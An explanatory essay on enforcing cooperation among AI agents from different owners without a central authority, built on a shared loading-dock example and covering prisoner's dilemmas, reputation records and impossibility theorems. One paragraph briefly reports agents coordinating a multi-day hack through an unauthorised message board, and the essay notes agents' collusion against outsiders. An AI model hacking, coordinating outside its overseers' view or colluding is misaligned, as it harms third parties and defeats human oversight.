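# Can cooperation among independently built AI agents be enforced without a central authority?

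## What enforcing cooperation means, and what a central authority supplies

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, such as placing orders or booking deliveries, with little human direction. They cooperate when each gives up some benefit to itself so that all end up better off than if each had acted selfishly, which is called defecting. Enforcement means making an agent lose more by defecting than it gains, without relying on the agent's own values to restrain it. In human societies, much of this enforcement is done by a central authority, a single body that can identify, judge and sanction every participant and that participants cannot opt out of. Agents from different companies often have no such authority over them.

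Suppose several firms jointly lease a loading dock. A manufacturer's purchasing agent books slots for incoming parts, a supplier's selling agent for outgoing goods, and a haulier's scheduling agent for its lorries. The shared calendar accepts any booking an agent makes. Spare bookings are free and help if a lorry is late, so each agent has a reason to hold more slots than it needs. If they all do this, the calendar fills with bookings nobody uses, and lorries queue outside a half-empty dock. No firm can reprogram or remove another firm's agent.

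The same situation arises in practice when competing teams' agents share a computing cluster or companies' agents negotiate over supplies. Both examples come from *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for such situations. In the paper's terms, an agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A single principal behind all the agents can settle any dispute by decree, but several principals need mutual agreement, a rule fixed beforehand or an arbiter they all accept. To organise this, the protocol provides a coordinator for each session and a route to human arbiters, which should help principals who have already agreed to join and to respect the outcome. It is less clear why an agent would keep to an agreement when it would gain by breaking it.

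### The dilemma for two agents and for many

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of that temptation. Two agents each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

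At the dock, cooperating means booking only the slots one needs. If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first agent gains one unit by defecting either way, and the second faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 2. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

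The public goods game extends it to many players. Each of *n* agents starts with *e* units and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor *r*, which is larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and everyone receives an equal share of it whether they paid in or not. Agent *i* therefore ends up with

*e* − *c*ᵢ + (*r*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

If four agents have ten units each and the pot is doubled and split equally, each agent finishes with 20 units when everyone contributes everything and 10 when no one contributes. But each unit an agent contributes returns only half a unit to that agent. If one agent keeps its ten units while the other three contribute all of theirs, it finishes with 25 and the others finish with 15 each.

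The problem is worse in larger groups. With a hundred agents and the same doubling, a contributed unit returns two hundredths of a unit to its contributor. When one agent defects, each of the others loses only a fifth of a unit, which is hardly worth pursuing. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's general conclusion that self-interested individuals will not serve their common interest unless the group is quite small, or unless there is coercion "or some other special device". Enforcement without a central authority has to be such a device or rely on coercion by the agents themselves.

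Cooperation in this sense can harm outsiders. When agents acting as sellers jointly keep prices high, they are cooperating at the buyers' expense. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists exclusion and collusion among the possible downsides of making machines better at cooperating.

### Coordination, goodwill and design

Much of what looks like enforced cooperation is coordination, which is easier. In a coordination problem, agents need to settle on the same plan, and once they have, none of them gains by deviating. Long's version of the stag hunt is an example. Two hunters who hunt the stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if the other also goes after hares. A hunter left alone with the stag gets 0. Each hunter therefore does best to cooperate if the other does, getting 4 instead of 3. A hunter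 who doubts the partner is safer going after a hare, so doubt can still prevent cooperation, but reassurance may be enough to remove it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that is certain the other will cooperate has even more reason to defect.

Driving involves both problems. Everyone wants to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else. But in Dafoe and colleagues' parking example, a driver waiting for a car to pull out of a space would gladly let the cars behind go past, except that one of them might take the space, and their drivers cannot credibly promise not to.

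Training an agent to be considerate is also different from enforcing cooperation. If every developer did it, the dock might run well. But other firms cannot easily check the training, and a considerate agent gets 0 when it meets a defector, so a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to train its agent to be less considerate. It is also unsafe to assume that agents will be considerate by default, since recent language models tend to defect in social dilemmas when no mechanism is in place.

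An owner can also impose behaviour by design, for instance with a line of code that caps its agent's bookings at the number of lorries due. This removes the option to defect, whereas enforcement leaves the option open but penalises it. Design is more reliable, but each firm at the dock can use it only on its own agent.

### The jobs of an authority

Someone with power over the whole dock would do several jobs at once. Listing them separately is useful because different arrangements might do different ones.

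1. **Admit and identify.** The authority decides who may take part and ties each action to a lasting identity. If an agent can come back under a new name, a sanction costs it no more than the new name does.
2. **Observe.** It finds out what the agents did. At the dock this means matching bookings against lorries that arrived.
3. **Decide what counts as a violation.** An unused slot may be hoarding, or it may be a breakdown on the motorway.
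4. **Sanction.** It imposes a cost on the agent because of what it did. The cost may be a fine, a loss of priority or exclusion.
5. **Pay for the sanctioning.** Watching and punishing use up resources, and the benefit goes to everybody. Agents left to do it themselves face a second public goods game on top of the first. An authority can charge all of them a fee.

These jobs depend on one another, and the payoffs above show how. Let *p* be the chance that the authority sanctions an agent that defected, *q* the chance that it mistakenly sanctions one that cooperated, and *s* the size of the sanction. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation now yields 2 − *qs* on average and defection 3 − *ps*. Cooperation pays better when

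(*p* − *q*) × *s* > 1,

and the condition against a defecting partner is the same. An authority that catches every defector and makes no mistakes needs a sanction only slightly above 1. If it catches half of them and wrongly punishes one cooperator in ten, the sanction has to exceed 2.5. If it cannot tell the two apart at all, *p* equals *q* and no sanction is large enough. Severity can make up for poor observation up to a point, but it also adds to what innocent agents lose.

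The classical case for giving all this to one body comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words". Long tested the idea on software agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Standard agents of this kind often fail to learn long-term cooperation when defecting earns more reward in the short term. Long gave agents in a simulated state of nature some awareness of how their opponents learn, and let them set up by majority vote a sovereign that altered their rewards. Long reports that these agents cooperated. The result fits the inequality well enough, but it is weaker evidence about the dock, because the experimenter's code changes the rewards directly in a simulation, while between companies somebody would have to collect the fine.

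### Closed and open systems

A closed system is a set of agents that one operator admits, configures and can remove. In an open system, the agents belong to many owners and may join and leave, and no operator controls them all. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, similarly distinguish collections of agents under a unified control plane from networks in which agents from diverse developers work together. They think an open network requires, among other things, registration of agents, vetting of resources, and governance. These cover a good part of the list above, so those jobs still have to be done when no single operator controls the system.

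Most real systems lie between the two ends. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues, 2018) describes several city services by their degree of openness. A fleet of ambulances is mostly closed, so a dispatch algorithm can assign the vehicles. Taxis are more open because rules and protocols do not fully determine what the drivers do, so the system has to influence them through incentives. Self-driving cars at a junction, each acting for its own passenger, are more open still, and for these the paper turns to auctions and market-like control. As systems become more open, their designers lose the power to give orders and have to rely on incentives.

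Closing a system does not guarantee control either. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August.

### From benevolent agents to separate designers

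Researchers faced the problem of separate owners long before language models. In the mid-1980s, nearly everyone in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of programs working together, assumed that the programs had identical or compatible goals. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this the benevolent agent assumption and dropped it. One of their examples was an automated secretary that must agree on a schedule with someone else's automated secretary while representing its own owner's wishes.

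In Rosenschein and Genesereth's scheme, each agent proposes a set of joint outcomes that it would accept. The outcomes that appear in every agent's set become the deal, and a fair arbiter picks one if there are several. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent can expect a payoff of 1 without a deal, so suppose that each offers every outcome that gives it more. Each agent's set then contains mutual cooperation and the outcome in which it alone defects, so the sets overlap only at mutual cooperation. This resolves the dilemma only because Rosenschein and Genesereth also stipulate that agents must carry out the deal. Their scheme doesn't assume that agents are benevolent, but it still needs somebody to compel them to keep their deals.

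The assumption dropped in 1985 returned in another form in the 1990s, when work on "social laws" again relied on obedience. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. They thought it unreasonable to expect one person to write all the programs. They also doubted that the robots could resolve every conflict as it arose, since a central arbiter might be overwhelmed with requests and negotiation might be needed at every step. They proposed restrictions that the programmers accept beforehand, such as keeping to the right of a path.

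The simplest law they analysed sends every robot along one snaking route through a grid of *n* by *n* squares. This prevents collisions, but a robot that needs to reach the next aisle may have to travel through the whole grid, which takes on the order of *n*² steps. A more flexible law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrived first.

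Shoham and Tennenholtz state that the guarantee against collisions holds provided that all programmers abide by the law. Programmers have a reason to make their robots keep right, since a robot that doesn't is likely to crash. But a robot that ignores the queue at a junction gets through sooner as long as the others give way, so a programmer who cared only about delivery times might be tempted to write it that way. Tennenholtz (1998) later conceded that the theory assumed agents obey the designer's law, that some laws might be irrational for agents with different designers, and that the theory had neglected whether its laws were stable. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) still defined a social law as something that "the agents shall obey".

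Researchers who started from the assumption of separate owners were already concerned with stability. In *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) described a personal software agent that has to arrange meetings with other people's agents and get information from corporate ones. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein then asked what negotiation rules would suit machines that different parties had programmed for different ends. They wanted rules that give no company an incentive to build a manipulative agent, and they preferred rules that need no central decision-maker. They thought stability was especially important in open systems, where newcomers bring new goals and strategies. If following the rules is in each member's own interest, good behaviour can continue even after every member has been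 replaced.

Enforcement without an authority would have to achieve something close to this, though at some loss of efficiency. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compared two mechanisms for agents that keep the value of their goals private, and found that the strict one was more stable but less efficient than the tolerant one.

### Voluntary cooperation and imposition

Promise theory, a framework that dates from 2004 and grew out of software for managing data centres, starts from the assumption that no agent controls any other. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) gives its basic rule as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." One agent offers some behaviour, and another separately promises to accept it. Influence passes between them only where offer and acceptance overlap, so the receiving agent always has the final say. Burgess calls this voluntary cooperation,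 and calls an attempt to induce acceptance by force an imposition. He argues that impositions are generally ineffective, because the receiver may not notice them and may have no reason to comply.

Burgess applies this argument to policing, noting that some agents will be unable or unwilling to comply. Taken alone, the argument would make sanctions hopeless, but it is reasoning from definitions and does not measure how often sanctions work. It is also a much stronger objection to some sanctions than to others. A fine requires either the offender's consent or someone with access to its money, whereas refusing to deal with the offender again is a decision about one's own conduct. Burgess names backing away from a bad relationship as a strategy for self-protection. Exclusion by individual partners is therefore the easiest sanction for agents to impose without an authority, as long as they recognise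 the offender and have someone else to deal with.

The framework also shows roughly how much an authority reduces the number of relationships agents need. Burgess says that where trust is minimal, every agent has to promise every other agent that it will play its part. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If all hundred accept one central body, they need only a hundred such relationships, one between each agent and that body.

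### How differences among the agents matter

Agents from separate developers are heterogeneous, meaning they differ in goals, patience, norms, capability or design because different parties built or instructed them. Qian and colleagues mention differences in goals, safety policies and risk tolerances, and say that agents sometimes have an incentive to misreport. Each kind of difference affects a separate part of the enforcement problem.

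Differences in goals and payoffs change how large a sanction has to be. The condition derived above had 1 on its right-hand side because every agent gained one unit by defecting. If the haulier faces a heavy penalty for late delivery, an extra slot may be worth four units to it, and a sanction that deters everyone else will not deter the haulier. An authority could try to find out what a slot is worth to each agent and adjust the sanction, but other agents may not be able to. In an example from Zlotkin and Rosenschein, the lanes at an intersection show where each of two cars is heading, but not how much each has at stake in getting there.

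Norms affect what counts as a violation. One firm may consider it prudent to hold a single reserve slot, while another considers it hoarding. If the second firm's agent then retaliates, the first firm's agent interprets this as an unprovoked attack, and two agents willing to cooperate can end up punishing each other. Burgess makes the related point that independent agents may use the same words to mean different things.

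A more capable agent may hide its defections better, which lowers *p* for that agent alone. It may also watch its partners more closely than they can watch it, since a service in a data centre has far more energy for checking its neighbours than a battery-powered vehicle. Weak agents break rules by mistake, and an observer who sees only the broken rule may not be able to tell incompetence from bad faith.

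Design matters because agents have to understand and predict one another before they can enforce one another's commitments. Two copies of a program can each work out what the other would do, but agents built on different models and code may not even record events in the same format. Qian and colleagues point out that a widely used protocol for passing tasks between agents assumes a single principal. Separately designed agents are also updated separately, so one that behaved well last month may be running on a different model today.

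The more patient an agent is, the more a future loss weighs against a present gain. Theorists write δ both for how much an agent values the future and for the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows. An agent that will deal with the same partners every week for years has a lot to lose by cheating them, but one that its owner starts for a single purchase and then shuts down may have nothing to lose, unless the loss falls on its owner.

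## Repeated dealings and reputation

If two agents expect to deal with each other again, each can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. This doesn't require a fine, an arbiter or anyone's consent. In the simplest version, permanent retaliation, an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects in every later round.

Take the purchasing agent and the selling agent at the loading dock, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and δ as the chance of another round. If both cooperate throughout, each expects

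2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects gets 3 once. After that its partner defects in every round, so the best it can do is defect too and get 1 each time, for an expected total of

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays at least as well when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 the agents expect to play only two rounds in total, so this requirement is mild. The threat is also credible, because an agent that expects its partner to defect in every round does best by defecting too.

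For repeated dealings to sustain cooperation, the agents must not know which round is the last. If both know that their contract ends with the tenth delivery, nothing deters them from defecting in the tenth round, so both do. Their behavior in the ninth round then has no effect on the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Permanent retaliation also works badly when agents mistake cooperation for defection. If an agent's cooperation looks like a defection one time in a hundred, perhaps because a lorry broke down, a pair of agents will stop cooperating for good after about fifty rounds on average. They could instead retaliate for two rounds and start afresh, but this shorter punishment deters only more patient agents. A defector then loses δ + δ², which outweighs its gain of 1 only if δ is at least about 0.62.

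### What the folk theorem does and doesn't establish

Permanent retaliation illustrates a general result called the folk theorem. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) states it for patient players who see everything the others do. Almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is then the outcome of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure alone.

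At the dock, an agent can secure a payoff of 1 by always defecting, so mutual cooperation can be sustained because it gives both agents more. The same is true of an arrangement in which the selling agent always cooperates while the purchasing agent defects in two of every five rounds. The purchasing agent then averages 2.4 and the selling agent 1.2. If the selling agent ever refused, both would drop to 1, so a patient selling agent accepts exploitation under the same threat that can enforce fair cooperation.

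Universal defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are, because no agent gains by cooperating with partners who will defect whatever it does. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but not whether agents will reach it. Wolitzky mentions the "missing choreographer" problem, that nobody tells the players which equilibrium to play. He knew of no work on whether this problem gets harder in larger groups when the game is repeated. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from experiments with people and found that cooperation is more likely to arise where it can be an equilibrium, though this doesn't guarantee it.

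### Agents with more to gain or less to lose

The threshold of 1/2 assumed that both agents face the same temptation. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent would get 5 by defecting against a cooperator. Its condition becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4,

so it has to expect four rounds where the selling agent needs only two. If δ is 0.6, the selling agent has enough to lose and the purchasing agent doesn't. The purchasing agent defects, and a selling agent that foresees this has no reason to cooperate either. The pair's cooperation depends on whichever agent is harder to deter. (With these payoffs the two firms would do even better if the purchasing agent took the extra slot and paid for it, since 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2, but then they need a way to enforce the payment.)

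Differences in patience work the same way, because each agent's δ has to reach its own threshold. An agent with only one task to do has a δ of 0, which is below any threshold.

### Many partners

In larger groups, cooperation depends heavily on who knows about a defection. Wolitzky points out that if everyone sees every action, the discount factor δ that permanent retaliation requires doesn't depend on the number of players. But he considers this assumption extreme for large groups.

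Suppose, then, that there are *N* agents and that chance pairs them anew in every round. Each agent remembers only what its own partners did to it, and retaliates only against those that cheated it. Defecting still gains 1 now. It costs 1 each time the agent meets the same partner again, which happens with probability 1/(*N* − 1) in any later round. The expected loss covers the gain when

δ/(1 − δ) × 1/(*N* − 1) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ (*N* − 1)/*N*.

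This is the familiar 1/2 with two agents, 0.9 with ten, and 0.999 with 1,000, so an agent in a group of 1,000 has to expect a thousand rounds. An agent tempted by 5 would have to expect about three thousand.

With a public record, every agent can see who has defected. If none will cooperate with a defector, then a defector loses 1 in every later round, whoever its partner is, so the threshold returns to 1/2 for any number of agents.

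This depends on partners being able to see the record and acting on it. Suppose only a share *s* of them act on it, while the rest cooperate with everybody. An agent with a ruined record has no reason to cooperate with the rest, so it keeps cheating them and gets 3 each time. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(2*s*). If three quarters of the agents act on the record, the threshold rises to 2/3. If only half do, because the other half cannot read the record or do not trust it, no amount of patience is enough, and the record would deter nobody in this model.

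Agents could also avoid the problem by staying with one partner, but this works only if they lose enough by leaving. Wolitzky describes a model in which agents can leave at any time and immediately find a new partner who knows nothing about them. If new partners cooperated from the start, an agent could cheat, leave and cheat again, getting 3 in every round. So new partners have to defect against each other for some rounds before they cooperate. With the dock's payoffs and δ = 0.9, the minimum is two such rounds. Every newcomer, honest or not, gets lower payoffs during these rounds.

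### Contagion

Agents without a shared record can still do better than by relying on private memory alone. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) studied what economists now call contagion strategies, which work even if agents cannot recognise one another. Every agent starts by cooperating. Once a partner defects against it, an agent defects against everyone from then on, and its later partners do the same.

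The number of defectors roughly doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, about two thirds of the agents are defecting after ten rounds and practically all after thirteen. An agent that starts this and keeps defecting ends up worse off if δ is above about 0.93. With private memory, δ had to be above 0.999.

Agents may not want to pass the contagion on. A patient agent that meets its first defection might prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the collapse of the cooperation it benefits from. Ellison solved this by softening the punishment, for example by letting a random signal that everyone sees restart cooperation from time to time. With the right frequency of restarts, an agent that has met only cooperation is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Defecting becomes more attractive once others have begun to defect, so an agent that has met a defection is willing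 to spread it. The restarts also allow cooperation to survive small amounts of noise.

Ellison doubted that the scheme would work in practice. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, quote his remark that it would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected. He added that in large populations the assumption that all players are rational and know each other's strategies may be "fairly implausible". It is even less plausible for agents whose developers keep their code private. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation among anonymous players collapses in large populations if each has some small independent chance of being a player who always defects.

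Heller and Mohlin (2018) explain in *Observations on Cooperation* why one such agent does so much damage. The others know that it exists, so even after a long run of cooperative partners they infer that the contagion has probably started somewhere, and they no longer have a reason to keep cooperating. Heller and Mohlin also cite experiments in which people's behaviour did not match contagion strategies.

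Some versions are sturdier. Dilmé (2016), in a paper also titled *Cooperation in Large Societies*, found equilibria that survive the presence of such agents, but according to Heller and Mohlin, they do so only when defecting gains an agent exactly as much against a defector as against a cooperator. The dock's payoffs happen to meet this condition, but wouldn't if any one of them changed slightly. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2023), in *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, analysed a form of contagion that tolerates some noise. They found that its benefits shrink faster than those of a fixed partnership as noise and the gain from defecting increase, so it is best suited to low-stakes dealings.

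### What a record has to contain

Contagious punishment hurts innocent agents because nobody knows who cheated first. With a record of past behavior, agents can punish the one that cheated. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when agents treat a partner according to how it has treated others.

But a bare list of defections isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish cheating from punishing a cheat. Suppose the haulier's agent cheats the purchasing agent. The selling agent sees this in the record and defects against the haulier's agent, as it should, but now has a defection on its own record. If its next partner sees only that defection, the partner will punish the selling agent for punishing a cheat. A selling agent that foresees this has an incentive to cooperate with the haulier's agent instead.

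When a record contains only an agent's own actions, a defection reduces the agent's future earnings by the same amount, *L*, whoever the partner was. The agent will cooperate with cooperators only if *L* is at least as large as the gain from defecting against one. It will be willing to punish a defector by defecting only if *L* is no larger than the gain from doing so. At the dock both gains are 1, so *L* would have to be exactly 1. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, no value of *L* works. Wolitzky reports that universal defection is then the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one in which every agent would lose by departing from its strategy.

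If the record includes the context of each defection, an agent can punish a defector without damaging its own reputation. In a scheme from Kandori's paper, every agent starts with a good label and gets a bad one if it defects against a partner whose label is good. Agents cooperate with partners labelled good and defect against those labelled bad. The selling agent therefore keeps its good label when it punishes the haulier, whose label was already bad.

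*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that a record can work with less information. If updates to an agent's record can depend on what both partners did, a large population can sustain any action that gives each agent more than it could secure alone. One such rule in Wolitzky's survey, applied to the prisoner's dilemma, counts an agent as good if all its past dealings ended in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. An agent can punish a cheat by defecting and keep a good record, because the cheat defects too. But when one agent cheats a cooperating partner, both get a bad record. Nobody cheats in the equilibrium, but separately built agents make mistakes, so a cooperating agent could still end up with a bad record because of its partner's error.

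Wolitzky notes that a record of each agent's own actions supports cooperation much more robustly if agents can walk away instead of defecting. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate doesn't want to leave, so its partners needn't ask whether a departure was justified. Burgess recommended backing away from a bad relationship for self-protection, and this is a further advantage of doing so.

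Reputation also depends on someone reporting how each agent has behaved. Wolitzky describes a model in which partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they act, and this is enough to support cooperation under fairly permissive conditions. In practice, people don't always report honestly. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and answered a bad one with another, which gave buyers a reason not to report bad experiences. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

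Reputation may also fail to spread between groups. Wolitzky cites a study of rural western Kenya by Miguel and Gugerty, who found that ethnically diverse areas had less school funding and worse-maintained wells. School committees there also recorded fewer sanctions in their minutes against parents who were behind on their fees. Miguel and Gugerty suggest that information and mutual obligations flow within groups but not between them. Consistent with this, people in experiments in Kampala favoured their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were. Agents that exchange records only with agents from the same developer might face a similar problem.

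### When partners see a few past actions

Labels like Kandori's work only if somebody keeps them up to date. Heller and Mohlin asked what agents could achieve with much less information. In their model, agents from an effectively infinite population meet in random pairs, and each sees only a few randomly chosen actions from its partner's past dealings with others. Most agents maximise their long-run payoff, but a small share are committed to some fixed behaviour regardless of payoff.

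The outcome depends on the same comparison of gains as before. Suppose an agent that cooperates with a defector gets −2 instead of 0, say because its lorry misses a ferry. Defecting then gains 1 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector. Heller and Mohlin proved that cooperation is stable in games of this kind if agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. The normal agents cooperate when they see no defection and defect when they see two or more. When they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate.

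This mixed response is necessary. If every agent overlooked a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally with little risk of punishment, because two of its defections would almost never appear in the same sample. If every agent punished a single defection, each punishment would appear in later samples as another defection and provoke more than one further defection on average, until cooperation collapsed. With the payoffs just given, two observed actions, and committed agents who choose by coin toss, one sixth of the normal agents punish a single defection and the rest overlook it.

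When an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, the result is reversed and universal defection is the only outcome. Agents then prefer to cheat partners with clean samples, who are the most likely to cooperate, so they treat a habitual defector better than an honest agent. This proof assumes that agents base their behaviour only on the sample. Heller and Mohlin also drop that assumption and still show that full cooperation is impossible.

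The dock's original payoffs fall exactly on the boundary. Cooperation can be an equilibrium there, but only universal defection withstands small groups of agents deviating together.

Heller and Mohlin also found that giving agents more information about each other's past dealings can prevent cooperation. If each sampled dealing shows what both sides did, cooperation is possible in only some prisoner's dilemmas. If it shows only how the agent treated partners who cooperated, cooperation is possible in all of them, because the record leaves out punishments of defectors, which could be mistaken for cheating.

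### When agents choose what to disclose

Unlike Heller and Mohlin's agents, those in Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) can tamper with what others see. After each dealing, an agent sees the new entry for its record and can erase it. It doesn't need to be able to invent good entries. Partners see the entries that remain, but not how many dealings the agent has had. Pei gives the example of some restaurants bribing customers to remove bad reviews from the review site Yelp.

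Pei proved that if agents live long enough, they almost always defect, in every equilibrium. This happens even though only an agent that has often cooperated can show many good entries.

1. An agent can always keep its present record by erasing whatever comes next, so its prospects never get worse.
2. It will therefore cooperate only if doing so improves its prospects by enough to repay the cost.
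3. Its prospects can improve only so far, because there is a highest payoff that the game can give. This limits how many times anyone can induce it to cooperate.
4. Once its prospects are as good as they can get, it defects for the rest of its life. If agents live long and do cooperate when young, most of the population at any moment has reached this stage.

Pei's proof includes an upper bound on how often agents can cooperate. Suppose that, apart from the risk of not surviving, agents value a payoff in the next round at 99 per cent of the same payoff now. With the dock's payoffs, agents that live for 1,000 rounds on average can cooperate in at most 27 per cent of their dealings. For agents that live for 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 3 per cent. The bound is much weaker for more patient agents. If they value the next round at 99.99 per cent and live for 1,000 rounds on average, it does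 not limit cooperation at all.

Agents with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. In Pei's construction, agents are juniors until they first cooperate and seniors afterwards. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and seniors defect against everyone. Juniors accept being exploited so that they can become seniors, but if agents live too long, there are too few juniors for the seniors to exploit. With the dock's payoffs and records that depend only on each agent's own conduct, agents of any lifespan never cooperate in equilibria that are robust to small private variations in payoffs.

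The payoffs that help cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model hurt it in Pei's, and vice versa. The decisive difference is that an agent in Pei's model can make sure its past defections never turn up in a later sample, whereas in Heller and Mohlin's model any past defection may. Long life alone cannot explain why cooperation collapses in Pei's model, because Heller and Mohlin's agents are very patient and live indefinitely. Committed defectors cannot explain it either, since Pei's model has none.

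Pei's theorem also assumes that partners cannot count an agent's dealings. If partners could count them, they would be able to detect an erased entry, and the proof would no longer apply. But someone other than the agent would have to keep the count.

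## What a small share of unconditional defectors does to a large population

An unconditional defector defects whatever the other agents do. Economists call it a bad commitment type, but it need not be malicious. A scheduling agent might hoard slots because of a bug, or because its owner started it for a single delivery and there are no later rounds in which others could punish it. Thousands of independently built agents will almost certainly include a few like this.

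Contagion strategies fail when some agents always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem rules out cleverer strategies too if the population is large and its members are anonymous. In such a population, even if only one agent in a hundred is committed to defecting, the others defect almost all the time in every equilibrium.

### What the theorem assumes

Agents are anonymous in the relevant sense if each one's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the others take each action. This is true of a public goods game, and of a prisoner's dilemma where agents are paired at random and act before learning who their partner is. They cannot cooperate with one agent while defecting against another, even if they later see everything that happened.

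Defecting must also be "pairwise dominant", meaning that whenever one agent defects and another cooperates, the defector gets more in that round by at least some fixed amount *c*. The prisoner's dilemma with random partners satisfies this because both agents have nearly the same chance of meeting a cooperator. With the dock's payoffs, the condition still holds if no pair of agents is more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other pair, even if past behaviour affects who meets whom. If cooperators found one another much more reliably than this limit allows, they might do better than defectors.

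Finally, the distribution of the number of unconditional defectors has to be smooth, meaning roughly that each number is as likely as the next. If every agent has the same independent chance of being an unconditional defector, however small, the distribution becomes smooth as the population grows.

### Why the other agents defect too

Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being an unconditional defector. The rest are rational, meaning they maximise their own long-run payoff. For any one rational agent, the chance that exactly nine of the other 999 are unconditional defectors is 12.6 per cent. The chance of exactly ten is the same, and the chance of exactly eleven is 11.4 per cent.

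1. The rational agent could copy the unconditional defectors by defecting in every round. If there are ten of them, the population then behaves exactly as if there were eleven.
2. Eleven is nearly as likely as ten, so one more defector is hardly evidence of copying. Averaged over all the possible numbers, the copycat earns almost as much as a real unconditional defector.
3. Copying cannot pay in equilibrium, so unconditional defectors cannot earn much more than rational agents do.
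4. But in every round in which a rational agent cooperates, it gets at least *c* less than the unconditional defectors. If it cooperated often, they would earn much more than it does. It must therefore defect in nearly every round.

The second step is less obvious than the others, because the population could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if it counted too many defectors. Suppose the threshold were eleven. A copycat would trigger the collapse if there were exactly ten real defectors. But about 42 per cent of the time there are eleven or more real defectors, and cooperation collapses without any copying. A higher threshold makes these collapses rarer, but it also makes a single copycat less likely to trigger a collapse.

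Patience doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on δ. In the previous section, agents that relied on private memory in a population of 1,000 could cooperate if they expected a thousand rounds, but anonymous agents that face a smooth distribution of defectors gain nothing from expecting a million. Perfect observation doesn't help either. Even if everyone sees that a particular agent defects in every round, they cannot tell whether it chose to, and they cannot punish only that agent.

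Earlier impossibility results were weaker in this respect. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014), Pai, Roth and Ullman studied large games in which the signals agents receive are so noisy that one agent's action hardly changes them. For a given δ, such agents can do little better than play an approximate equilibrium of the single round every time. This result would not hold with better signals, and Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that such results don't rule out cooperation as agents become ever more patient.

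### How large the population has to be

The theorem comes with an explicit bound. Let *U* be the average payoff in some equilibrium and *U*\* the average payoff if everyone defects. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

|*U* − *U*\*| ≤ (1 − *z*) × *b*(1 + *c*)/*c* × Δ.

Here *z* is the chance that an agent is an unconditional defector, and *b* is the most that one agent can change the population's total payoff by switching away from defection. Δ measures how detectable one extra defector is. It is the largest change that adding one can make to the probability of any set of possible counts.

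Dividing the dock's payoffs by three puts them on the required scale. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3, so full cooperation is worth an extra 1/3 per agent. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses 1/3 and gives its partner 2/3, so *b* is 1/3. Defecting gains 1/3 whatever the partner does, which makes *c* about 1/3 in a large population. The factor *b*(1 + *c*)/*c* therefore comes to 4/3. Dividing the whole bound by the 1/3 at stake, the share of the gains from cooperation that can survive is at most about

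4 × (1 − *z*) × Δ.

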